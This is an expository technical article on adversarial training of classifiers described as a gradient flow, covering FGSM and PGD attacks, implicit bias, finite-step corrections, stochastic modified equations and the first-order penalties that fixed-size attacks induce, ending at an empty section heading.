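# Gradient-flow descriptions of adversarial training and the regularisation they predict

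## What does it mean to describe adversarial training as a gradient flow?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, resistant to small deliberate changes in their input. Before each update, an algorithm perturbs the training inputs, within a set size, to raise the model's current loss (a measure of how badly it does on an example). The update then fits the model's parameters to these perturbed inputs instead of the originals, which standard training would use. One way to study how this affects the finished model is to let the updates become infinitely small. Training then follows a differential equation, called a gradient flow, whose terms show which properties of the model the perturbations penalise.

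### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet classified it differently. The weakness does not require a deep network. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error once they changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

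Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem. The aim is to choose parameters θ that minimise

R(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input, y is its label, L is the loss, δ is the perturbation and R is the robust loss. The perturbation radius epsilon (ε in formulas) is the largest size allowed for δ, measured in a stated norm. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

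For a deep network the inner problem has no closed solution, so practitioners approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss by its linear approximation, L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL. The vector ∇ₓL is the input gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each coordinate of δ may move by at most ε, the dot product is largest when every coordinate moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient entry:

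δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size alpha (α) and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) ).

Proj moves any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that PGD does about as well as any attack that uses only gradients, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

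After the attack, training takes an ordinary gradient step on θ, treating the perturbed input as a constant. Besides epsilon, one round has three settings: the inner step size alpha, the number of inner steps K, and the outer step size eta (η) for the parameters.

### From gradient descent to gradient flow

Gradient descent on a loss L(θ) repeats the update θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ). Dividing by η gives (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η = −∇L(θₖ). Now let η go to zero and measure time as t = kη. The left side turns into a derivative, and the update becomes

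dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

This equation is gradient flow. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) describes gradient descent as Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation, applied to the flow. For adversarial training with an exact attack, the robust loss R replaces L.

With a small step size η, gradient descent can stay close to the flow. For example, if L(θ) = θ²/2 and θ starts at 1, the flow gives θ = e^(−t), which is 0.368 at time 1. Descent with η = 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.9 at each step and reaches 0.349 after ten steps, which is also time 1. With η = 2.5, descent multiplies θ by −1.5 at each step and diverges, whereas the flow has no step size and decays to zero.

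Theorists prefer the flow because the mathematics is easier. By the chain rule, the loss falls along the flow at the rate ‖∇L‖², so it never rises. With gradient descent, this is guaranteed only when the steps are small enough. The robust loss also has kinks, points where its gradient jumps, and Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) used continuous time in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* largely to avoid the technical difficulties these kinks cause. Feng and Paudice (2026) write in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that most theory on the dynamics of adversarial training assumes either infinitesimal steps or steps exponentially small in the dimension of the data.

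How far gradient descent can stray from the flow depends on the curvature of the loss. Elkabetz and Cohen derive a step size below which the two stay within a chosen distance up to a given time. If the loss is strongly convex (curving upwards in every direction), this step size does not depend on the time. If the loss is only convex, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the time, and if the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks, it can shrink exponentially. However, Elkabetz and Cohen also prove that for networks with ReLU-type activations, a flow that starts near zero passes through regions much closer to convex than the worst case. In their experiments on simple networks, a smaller step often changed the path only slightly.

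Gradient flow omits the step size η, which matters in deep learning. The sharpness of a loss is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. On a quadratic, gradient descent becomes unstable once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained a vision transformer on part of the CIFAR-10 image set with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose to the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900 and then hovered there, a regime known as the edge of stability. Gradient flow tracked gradient descent well until that point, but the two took different paths afterwards. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, notes that the edge of stability never occurs in the limit as η goes to zero, because the sharpness always stays below 2/η. Both papers study standard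 rather than adversarial training.

Gradient flow also leaves out noise, because it uses the whole data set, while practitioners compute each gradient on a random batch of examples. A stochastic differential equation can model this noise, and Gu, Guo and Li (2023) derive one for adversarial training in *Adversarial Training for Gradient Descent*. Adding noise does not fix the step-size problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that the usual equations of this kind reduce to gradient flow when the batch is the full data set, so they also fail at the edge of stability.

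The remaining omission, which is specific to adversarial training, is the error in the attack. The flow of the robust loss assumes the exact worst-case perturbation, which K steps of PGD only approximate. For a linear classifier, the sign attack finds this perturbation exactly, which is one reason so much of the theory begins with linear models.

### Norms, margins and implicit bias

A norm measures the size of a vector. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the l-infinity norm takes the largest of them. For w = (3, 4) the l2 norm is 5 and the l1 norm is 7.

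The dual norm gives the largest change that a perturbation of unit size can make to the linear function w · x. Take w = (3, 4). If l-infinity measures the perturbation, each coordinate can change by up to 1, so the best choice is δ = (1, 1) and the change is 3 + 4 = 7, the l1 norm of w. If l2 measures it, the best choice is δ = (0.6, 0.8) and the change is 5, the l2 norm of w. So l1 is dual to l-infinity, and l2 is dual to itself. At radius ε the changes are 7ε and 5ε. The gap can be much larger in higher dimensions. A vector of 10,000 weights of 0.01 each has l2 norm 1 and l1 norm 100. Many tiny pixel changes can therefore add up to a large change in the output, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples.

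A linear classifier predicts the label +1 when w · x is positive and −1 otherwise. A correctly classified point x with label y lies at Euclidean distance y(w · x)/‖w‖₂ from the decision boundary. For w = (3, 4) and the point (1, 1) with label +1, this distance is 7/5 = 1.4. The margin of a classifier is the smallest such distance over the training data, and the robust margin is the margin after the worst allowed perturbation. For the point above, the worst l-infinity perturbation of radius 0.5 lowers the score w · x from 7 to 3.5 and the distance to 0.7.

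If some linear classifier gets every training point right, the data are linearly separable, and usually infinitely many other classifiers do too. The logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)) does not single one out, because scaling up a correct w always lowers the loss, so no finite w attains the minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under gradient descent, the length of w grows without bound while its direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest l2 margin.

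This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. As w grows, each point's share of the gradient falls off exponentially with its score, so soon only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still contribute. The direction of w becomes a weighted sum of those points with non-negative weights, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution. The direction converges slowly. For almost every data set, its error falls like 1/log t while the loss falls like 1/t, so between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 the loss drops about a thousandfold but the error in direction only halves.

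This is the standard example of implicit bias, in which an optimisation method tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The loss has no margin term. Soudry and colleagues stress that the bias comes from gradient descent, whereas coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the largest margin for weights of unit l1 norm. The result also holds without a finite step size. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives it for gradient flow, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it for both gradient descent and gradient flow.

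### Three sources of regularisation

Regularisation is anything that makes training favour some models over others that fit the data about equally well. In adversarial training, it can come from the objective, the optimiser's path or its step size. Finding small weights at the end of a run is not enough to identify which of these produced them.

The penalty induced by adversarial training is part of the objective, so it is there whichever optimiser is chosen. For a linear classifier under l-infinity perturbations, the worst case can be worked out by hand, and the logistic loss at a training point becomes ln(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖₁)). Ordinary weight decay adds a norm outside the loss, but here the l1 norm of the weights is inside it, so its effect can fade once the model classifies a point with confidence. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with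 ε = 0.25 worked well, while l1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error.

Implicit bias arises from the path that training takes, and it acts on the robust loss as it does on the ordinary one. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient flow on the robust loss turns towards the solution with the largest robust margin. Changing the optimiser changes this bias but not the induced penalty.

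A finite-step correction disappears as eta goes to zero. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated it for standard training. Over a time η, the flow moves θ by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. One step of descent moves it by −η∇L only. To match descent, the flow needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L, which equals −(η/4) times the gradient of ‖∇L‖². Descent therefore follows more closely the flow of a modified loss,

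L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²,

and the error of a single step falls from order η² to order η³. In the one-parameter example above, the modified flow reaches 0.350 at time 1, against 0.349 for descent and 0.368 for the plain flow.

The gradient in this formula is with respect to the parameters. Penalties on the input gradient look similar but have a different origin and effect. It is also unclear how much the correction explains in deep networks. Barrett and Dherin took their experiments to suggest that it holds over much of the range of commonly used step sizes. Cohen and colleagues compared the trajectories directly and found that the correction improves slightly on gradient flow while training is stable but fails at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy arises. This more direct test counts against using the modified loss as a general account of large steps.

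### Three limits

"The gradient flow of adversarial training" can mean several things, depending on which quantities go to zero.

In one limit, the attack steps and the training steps shrink together. Gu and colleagues use a single step size η for both and keep the number of attack steps K fixed. Their attack follows the input gradient itself, without taking signs, so K steps from the original input produce a perturbation of order Kη, which vanishes as η shrinks. To leading order, the model therefore follows the gradient flow of standard training, and the attack adds a correction proportional to η. Barrett and Dherin's finite-step correction is of the same order, so a careful derivation has to include both.

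A second limit keeps epsilon fixed, assumes an exact attack and lets only the training step size go to zero. The result is the gradient flow of the robust loss, which is the setting Tsilivis and colleagues work in. The finite-step correction vanishes in this limit, leaving the induced penalty and the implicit bias.

The adversary's radius, epsilon, can also go to zero. For small epsilon the robust loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus epsilon times the average dual norm of the input gradient, a relation that Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, credit to earlier work by Finlay and Oberman. This expansion describes the objective, not the training dynamics. A flow appears when the classifier is refitted repeatedly, each time against an adversary of small radius. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean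 curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, analyse a modified version of such a scheme, with epsilon as the time step. As epsilon shrinks, the decision boundary moves at a speed determined by its curvature and the density of the data. Time in their equation measures the adversary's accumulated budget, and the equation describes the motion of the boundary in input space rather than changes in the classifier's parameters.

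## What penalty appears when each attack is a few small gradient steps?

When the attack steps and the training steps shrink together, the attack adds only a small correction to the gradient flow of standard training. Gu and colleagues calculated this correction, which acts like a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, so it favours parameters for which small input changes have little effect on the loss. Its strength depends on whether the examples in a batch share one perturbation or each have their own.

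### One update, expanded in the step size

Gu and colleagues analyse an attack that, unlike PGD, uses neither signs nor projection. The attacker maximises L(θ, x + δ) − cR(δ), where R is a convex function with its minimum at δ = 0 and the constant c sets its weight. The term cR(δ) replaces a hard limit on δ. The whole batch of B examples shares a single δ, which starts at zero. Each of the K attack steps adds η times the batch's average input gradient to δ. The parameter update then uses the same step size η.

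Let vⱼ be the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, xⱼ) at the j-th example, and let v̄ be its average over the batch. The first attack step gives δ₁ = ηv̄. The second step uses the gradient at the shifted inputs, but a shift of order η changes the gradient only by order η, and multiplying by the step size turns this into a difference of order η². Each later step also adds ηv̄ to leading order, so

δ_K = Kηv̄ + O(η²),

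where O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η². The function R has no effect at this order because its gradient is zero at δ = 0. Projection onto a fixed radius would have no effect either, since a small enough η keeps the perturbation inside the radius.

The algorithm then takes a gradient step on θ with every input moved by δ. Let Mⱼ be the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²L/∂θ∂x at the j-th example, which measures how the parameter gradient changes when the input moves. A Taylor expansion gives

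∇L(θ, xⱼ + δ) = ∇L(θ, xⱼ) + Mⱼδ + O(η²).

Averaging over the batch and substituting Kηv̄ for δ gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (batch average of ∇L) − Kη² M̄v̄ + O(η³).

Without the M̄v̄ term, this would be an ordinary stochastic gradient step. M̄ is the derivative of v̄ with respect to θ, so by the chain rule M̄v̄ is half the gradient of ‖v̄‖². To this order, an adversarial step on a batch is therefore an ordinary step with the penalty (Kη/2)‖v̄‖² added to the batch loss.

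### From the update to a differential equation

Each batch is random, so the next step is to average over batches. Let g(θ) be the average loss over the data, m the average input gradient, and V the variance of the input gradient, meaning the average of ‖v − m‖². The mean of B independent draws has an expected squared length of ‖m‖² + V/B. The expected change in one update is therefore

E[Δθ] = −η∇[ g + (Kη/2)‖m‖² + (Kη/2B)V ] + O(η³).

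Gu and colleagues also compute the second moment, which is the expected product of each pair of coordinates of Δθ:

E[ΔθΔθᵀ] = η²∇g∇gᵀ + (η²/B)Σ + O(η³).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameter gradient across examples. The attack does not appear in this formula because it changes the step by an amount of order η², and multiplying that by the rest of the step gives a term of order η³.

They then look for a stochastic differential equation that has the same two moments over a time η. Such an equation combines a drift, which works like a gradient flow, with noise from a Brownian motion W, the continuous analogue of a random walk. The method comes from Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, who developed it for standard training. Over a time η, Brownian motion has variance η, so the noise coefficient must be √(η/B)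 Σ^(1/2) to produce the required variance of η²Σ/B. The drift also needs the finite-step correction of ordinary gradient descent. Apart from differences of order η² in the drift, the result is

dΘ = −∇F(Θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(Θ)^(1/2) dW,

with the modified loss

F = g + (Kη/2)‖m‖² + (Kη/2B)V + (η/4)‖∇g‖².

Gu and colleagues include the variance term in the leading drift, with coefficient K/β, where β = 2B/η. The term is of order η, like the other corrections, so it vanishes as η goes to zero, though the notation can obscure this.

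Their main theorem bounds the error of this approximation over a fixed time T, which takes T/η updates with step size η. For any smooth test function of the parameters whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial, the expected values under the algorithm and the equation differ by at most Cη², where C does not depend on η. The test functions include all polynomials, so the theorem covers the mean and variance of the parameters. The bound is of order η² because each of the T/η updates contributes an error of order η³.

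This is a weak approximation, which compares distributions rather than individual runs. Li and colleagues contrast it with a strong approximation, which would require the two paths to stay close for each realisation of the noise. The weak notion suits stochastic gradient methods because the noise in a training step comes from drawing a batch and need not be Gaussian. The constant C may depend on the number of parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee accuracy for a large network at a practical step size. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) instead gives an equation for high-dimensional problems that does not require the step size to vanish.

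The theorem also requires the loss to have three continuous derivatives in the parameters and inputs jointly. This excludes networks with ReLU activations, which are not differentiable at zero. The input gradient and the mixed derivatives must stay bounded over the data while θ stays in a bounded region. The drift and the noise coefficient must change at a bounded rate as θ moves. For each example, ∇L and Mv may grow at most linearly with the length of θ.

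Sufficiently smooth activations and loss are not enough to guarantee that a neural network satisfies the theorem's growth conditions on the drift and noise, although Gu and colleagues write that they are. The model f(x) = abx with squared loss, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, breaks the linear-growth condition because its parameter gradient grows with the cube of the weights. Logistic regression also breaks it, because for weights perpendicular to x the vector Mv grows with the square of their length. The expansion of a single update still works for these models while the parameters remain bounded, but the theorem as stated does not cover them.

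A second theorem shows that, under further conditions, the distribution of Θ converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution as training continues. The drift must pull large parameters back towards zero, and Gu and colleagues note that an l2 penalty on the weights can achieve this. The gradient noise must also never vanish, but it does when a model fits every training example exactly under squared loss, because every individual gradient is then zero. The theorem is therefore of little use for networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

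### Shared and separate perturbations

Gu and colleagues interpret their equation as an explanation of robustness. In their account, adversarial training lowers the average loss and at the same time lowers the average of ‖v‖², the sensitivity of the loss at individual examples. For the algorithm they analyse, this is true only to a limited extent. The average of ‖v‖² equals ‖m‖² + V, so the input-gradient terms in F can be rewritten as

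(Kη/2) · [ (1 − 1/B)‖m‖² + (1/B) · average of ‖v‖² ].

With a batch of 100, 99% of the weight falls on the average gradient and 1% on the sensitivity of individual examples.

These two quantities can be very different, because the input gradients of different examples can cancel. For a linear model with squared loss, the input gradient is the residual (the prediction minus the target) times the weight vector w. If w = (3, 4) and two examples have residuals of 1 and −1, their input gradients are (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Each has squared length 25, but their average is zero. To first order, any shift that raises the loss on one example lowers it equally on the other, so an attack that applies the same shift to both cannot raise their average loss. Such cancellation is common. For example, the best intercept in a linear model makes the average residual zero, so m is also zero.

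In practice, adversarial training usually perturbs each example separately, as in the original min-max problem. Gu and colleagues do not derive this case, but a small change to their algebra gives the answer. With an attack step size α, the perturbation of the j-th example is δⱼ = Kαvⱼ to leading order. The expected extra term in the update is then −ηKα times the average of Mv, which corresponds to a penalty of

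(Kα/2) · average of ‖v‖² = (Kα/2)(‖m‖² + V).

A shared perturbation gives (Kη/2)(‖m‖² + V/B) instead. When α = η, the two penalties are equal for a batch of one. As the batch grows, the variance term shrinks under a shared perturbation but not under separate ones. So the claim that small gradient attacks penalise the squared input gradient at each example is right for the usual form of adversarial training, but mostly wrong for the algorithm in the theorem.

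### Why the penalty is half the rise in loss

Suppose an example has squared loss L = ½(w · x − y)², weights w = (3, 4) and a residual of 1. The loss is 0.5, and the input gradient is (3, 4), with squared length 25. If Kα = 0.01, the leading-order perturbation is (0.03, 0.04), which raises the prediction by 0.25 and the loss to ½ · 1.25² = 0.781. The first-order part of this rise in loss is 0.01 · 25 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.031 is second-order. An attack that takes ten steps of 0.001 and recomputes the gradient each time raises the loss to 0.819, so the expansion is rough at this size.

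The penalty in the modified loss is (0.01/2) · 25 = 0.125, half of the first-order rise, because the training step treats the perturbation as a constant. To first order, the attack raises the loss by δ · v, and both factors depend on the weights, since δ = Kαv. Differentiating through the attack as well would give the gradient of Kα‖v‖², and so the full penalty of 0.25. Holding δ fixed leaves out one of two equal contributions, which gives the gradient of (Kα/2)‖v‖².

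The factor of one half can also be explained by supposing that an adversary maximises the increase in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2Kα). To first order, its best choice is δ = Kαv, the same perturbation as above. The loss rises by 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125, and the difference is 0.125. A few small gradient steps thus work like a soft limit on the perturbation, which allows larger changes where the loss is more sensitive. This is why the penalty contains the square of the input gradient. With a hard limit, every example has the same budget, and the first-order penalty is epsilon times the unsquared dual norm of the input gradient, as *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets out.

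### Comparison with implicit gradient regularisation

The last term of F is the finite-step correction of standard training, which Barrett and Dherin call implicit gradient regularisation. It can be larger or smaller than the attack penalty. For a linear model and one example with residual r, the input gradient is rw and the parameter gradient is rx, so with α = η the attack penalty is 2K‖w‖²/‖x‖² times the finite-step correction. If K = 10, ‖w‖ = 1 and ‖x‖ = 10, this ratio is 0.2, so the correction is five times as large as the penalty. A researcher who changes η and attributes the result to the attack could easily be measuring the finite-step correction instead.

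Implicit gradient regularisation does not move a minimum of the loss, because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is zero wherever ∇L is zero. It can only change the path and, if there are many minima, which one training reaches. The attack penalty, however, can move a minimum when the model cannot fit all the data. Suppose that every input is x = 1, half the targets are 1 and half are 3, and the model predicts wx. Standard training ends at w = 2. Separate perturbations with Kα = 0.01 shift the minimum to about 1.98, while a shared perturbation with a batch of 100 shifts it about a hundredth as far.

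When the model can fit the data exactly, the attack penalty may do less than the finite-step correction. Barrett and Dherin trained the model f(x) = abx on one data point, for which all points on the curve ab = y/x are minima. The correction equals the loss times a factor that increases with a² + b², and larger training steps led to minima with smaller a² + b², as they had predicted. They did not consider attacks. The loss and the input gradient depend on a and b only through ab, and gradient flow on any function of ab keeps a² − b² constant. With a small attack penalty, the flow therefore ends at the same minimum as it would without one.

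As the step size η goes to zero, the attack penalty remains only if the number of attack steps K grows in proportion to 1/η. Kη then stays constant while the finite-step correction disappears. Gu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it holds K fixed. In this case, the penalty formula is accurate only if Kη is small, because a longer attack moves the input too far for a first-order expansion.

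### Numerical checks

Gu and colleagues first tested the theorem on a model whose equation they could solve exactly. Its loss is ½(θ − x)ᵀA(θ − x) plus a constant, with Gaussian inputs and a random 10-by-10 positive definite matrix A. They used batches of 20 and five attack steps, trained to time T = 2 and averaged the final loss over 100,000 runs. When they plotted the error against η on logarithmic axes, the slope was 2.081, close to the predicted 2. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so this model breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The agreement suggests the assumption is stricter than necessary. For standard training, Li and colleagues allow the corresponding bound to vary between examples as long as its average is finite.

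This experiment cannot detect the variance term. The input gradient here is A(x − θ), and its variance does not depend on θ, so the term contributes nothing to the drift. The experiment supports only the penalty on the average input gradient and the finite-step correction.

In the exact solution, the attack also speeds up training. Along a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the expected loss decays at rate 2λ + (2K + 1)ηλ². Gu and colleagues compare this with a rate of 2λ for standard training. The attack contributes 2Kηλ² of the difference because it pushes the inputs away from θ, which lengthens the step towards them. The remaining ηλ² is the finite-step correction, which also applies to standard training, although their formula for standard training omits it.

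The same model shows that the differential equation can give the wrong sign for effects beyond its stated accuracy. After the initial descent, batch noise stops the expected loss from falling below a floor. Solving the algorithm's own recursion shows that the attack raises this floor by about 5% for λ = 1, η = 0.01 and K = 5, whereas the differential equation predicts that the attack lowers it by about 5%. The gap is of order η², so it does not contradict the theorem.

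The second experiment used logistic regression on random five-dimensional data, with one Gaussian cluster per class. Gu and colleagues used batches of 10 and η = 0.005, and compared standard training with adversarial training using attacks of K = 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, over 50 random initialisations. They measured robustness by the average of ‖v‖², where lower values are better. This average first fell and then rose under standard training, and larger K gave lower values. Average test accuracy was 84% for standard training and 78% for adversarial training with K = 10.

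The direction of these results fits the equation, but the test is weak. In logistic regression, ‖v‖² is the squared residual times the squared length of the weights. Shrinking the weights to zero would give the best possible value, 0, but the model would ignore its input, so a low value alone does not show useful robustness. Gu and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack. They also held the intercept fixed, so the average residual can differ from zero and the penalty on ‖m‖² stays active, though its weight is only 0.025 in this setting. Fitting the intercept would largely remove that term near the minimum, leaving the variance term with a weight of only 0.0025 at K = 10. It is not obvious that penalties this small can explain a six-point loss of accuracy, and Gu and colleagues do not compare the size of the loss with the equation.

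The third experiment tested how the attack's strength affects the choice of an investment portfolio. Gu and colleagues simulated ten assets, with average return and risk both rising from the first to the tenth. The training loss combined the portfolio's expected loss with its average loss in the worst cases, while an adversary altered the return data, with a penalty for changing it. As the attack took more or larger steps, the portfolio approached an equal split among the ten assets. To separate the number of steps K from their size α, they held the product Kα at 0.2, 0.02 or 0.002 and varied K from 1 to 256, with 500 simulations. Portfolios with the same product were similar, and results varied less between simulations when the product was larger.

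This agrees with the formula δ_K ≈ Kαv, in which only the product of K and α matters. But the portfolio loss is linear in the returns apart from some kinks, so the attack gradient is constant between them. There, K steps of size α move a data point by exactly Kαv, and the product rule holds almost automatically. The theorem also doesn't cover this problem, because the loss has kinks and the algorithm perturbs each data point separately instead of using a shared perturbation. None of the three experiments trains a neural network. None varies the batch size either, which would show the difference between shared and separate perturbations.

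## What is penalised when the attack has a fixed size?

Adversarial training usually keeps the perturbation radius epsilon fixed. With an exact attack, it then follows the gradient flow of the robust loss. For small epsilon, the penalty in this loss is approximately epsilon times the unsquared dual norm of the input gradient. For linear models, exact formulas show how the penalty differs from weight decay and where the approximation fails.

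### The gradient of a maximum

For one example, let φ(θ) be the largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A change in θ alters the loss at every perturbation, and it can also alter which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows that the second effect does not matter to first order. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives a standard statement. Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and that L and its parameter gradient are continuous in θ and δ. Then φ changes in a direction h at the rate

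max over all worst perturbations δ̂ of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ̂, y).

If only one perturbation is worst, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals ∇L(θ, x + δ̂, y) with δ̂ held fixed. The gradient flow of the robust loss is then

dθ/dt = −average over (x, y) of ∇L(θ, x + δ̂, y).

The usual training step holds the perturbation constant while updating θ. For an attack of fixed size, this leaves out none of the first-order effect, whereas with a few small attack steps it leaves out half. Under an l2 limit, a small change in θ can change the worst perturbation's direction but not its length. Because the perturbation already points along the input gradient, turning it slightly does not change its dot product with that gradient to first order. The penalty is therefore the full first-order rise in loss.

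The theorem requires the attack to find a true maximiser. Take L = θδ² with θ > 0 and |δ| ≤ 1. The robust loss is θ, so its gradient is 1. But an attack that starts at δ = 0 stays there because the input gradient is zero, and the training gradient δ² is then 0. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal attack can produce a misleading outer update in this way. Because PGD may reach only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which that maximum is the worst case, which justifies training against a weaker adversary but not against the original one.

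### Kinks in the robust loss

When more than one perturbation maximises the loss, the robust loss can have a kink. In linear regression this happens at zero residual, where raising or lowering the prediction by the same amount increases the loss equally. The dual norm also introduces kinks. The l2 norm has one at w = 0, and the l1 norm has one wherever any weight is zero. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) avoids kinks by starting from non-zero weights and ending the analysis when Danskin's theorem first fails to give a gradient. Feng and Paudice set the l1 norm's derivative to zero for any weight that is zero, as PyTorch does.

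At a kink the flow has no single velocity to follow. The usual remedy is the Clarke subdifferential ∂R(θ), which *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) defines as follows. Take every limit of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable, then include all weighted averages of these limits. The flow becomes a differential inclusion,

dθ/dt ∈ −∂R(θ),

which requires only that the velocity belong to this set at almost every time. A general theorem guarantees that a solution exists for at least a short time.

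A regression with one weight shows that gradient flow can reach a kink in the robust loss and stay there, even though kinks make up a negligible part of the parameter space. The only data point is x = 1 with target 1, and ε = 0.1, so the robust loss is ½(|1 − w| + 0.1|w|)². Its gradient is −0.09 just below w = 1 and 0.11 just above. The subdifferential at w = 1 is the interval between these values, which contains zero, so the flow can stay there. Starting from w = 0, the flow reaches w = 1 at time 2.84 and stops. The flow of standard training approaches the same point but never reaches it. Gradient descent with a fixed step size will generally keep jumping from one side of the kink to the other.

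Ties also invalidate a common justification for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that any nonzero gradient at a worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher gives the counterexample L = θδ with |δ| ≤ 1, whose robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step makes θ negative and raises |θ|. A descent direction has to lower the loss at all the worst perturbations.

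It is unclear how much ties between perturbations matter in practice. Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points found clearly different perturbations with similar losses, so near-ties seem to be common. Latorre and colleagues designed a method that accounts for ties, and on CIFAR-10 it improved robustness faster than PGD early in training. But PGD did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which they say current theory cannot explain.

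### The first-order penalty

Let v again be the input gradient at an example. A Taylor expansion gives L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + δ · v plus a remainder. Over all perturbations of size at most ε, the largest value of δ · v is ε‖v‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. With g for the average ordinary loss, averaging over the data gives

R(θ) = g(θ) + ε · (average of ‖v‖∗) + O(ε²).

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, obtain this formula by substituting the best attack direction into the expansion. Wöhrer, in *Robust neural ODEs*, derives it for networks whose layers follow a differential equation. The penalty is the l1 norm of v under l-infinity attacks and the l2 norm under l2 attacks.

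The remainder is of order ε² if the input gradient changes by at most κ‖δ‖₂ when the input moves by δ. Integrating along the path from x to x + δ, as *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) does, then bounds the remainder by κ‖δ‖₂²/2. For l2 attacks of radius ε, this is κε²/2. In d dimensions, however, an l-infinity perturbation of radius ε can have l2 length ε√d, which raises the bound to κdε²/2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74.

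Training changes θ, so the remainder has to stay small for every θ the flow might visit. *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, a single bound of order ε² holds for all admissible parameters. The minimum values of the robust loss and the penalised loss therefore differ by at most order ε². For the two flows to agree, the gradients of the two losses must also be close. For l2 attacks, when the loss is smooth and v is not close to zero, Danskin's theorem gives the robust gradient as ∇L + Mδ̂ + O(ε²), where M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives and δ̂ is approximately εv/‖v‖₂. Since Mv/‖v‖₂ is the gradient of ‖v‖₂, the robust gradient equals the gradient of L + ε‖v‖₂ up to O(ε²).

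The penalty is weaker when training includes clean examples. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and perturbed inputs equally. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that this halves the weight of the penalty to ε/2. The argument gives reason to expect protection only against attacks measured in the norm used in training.

### Squared and unsquared norms

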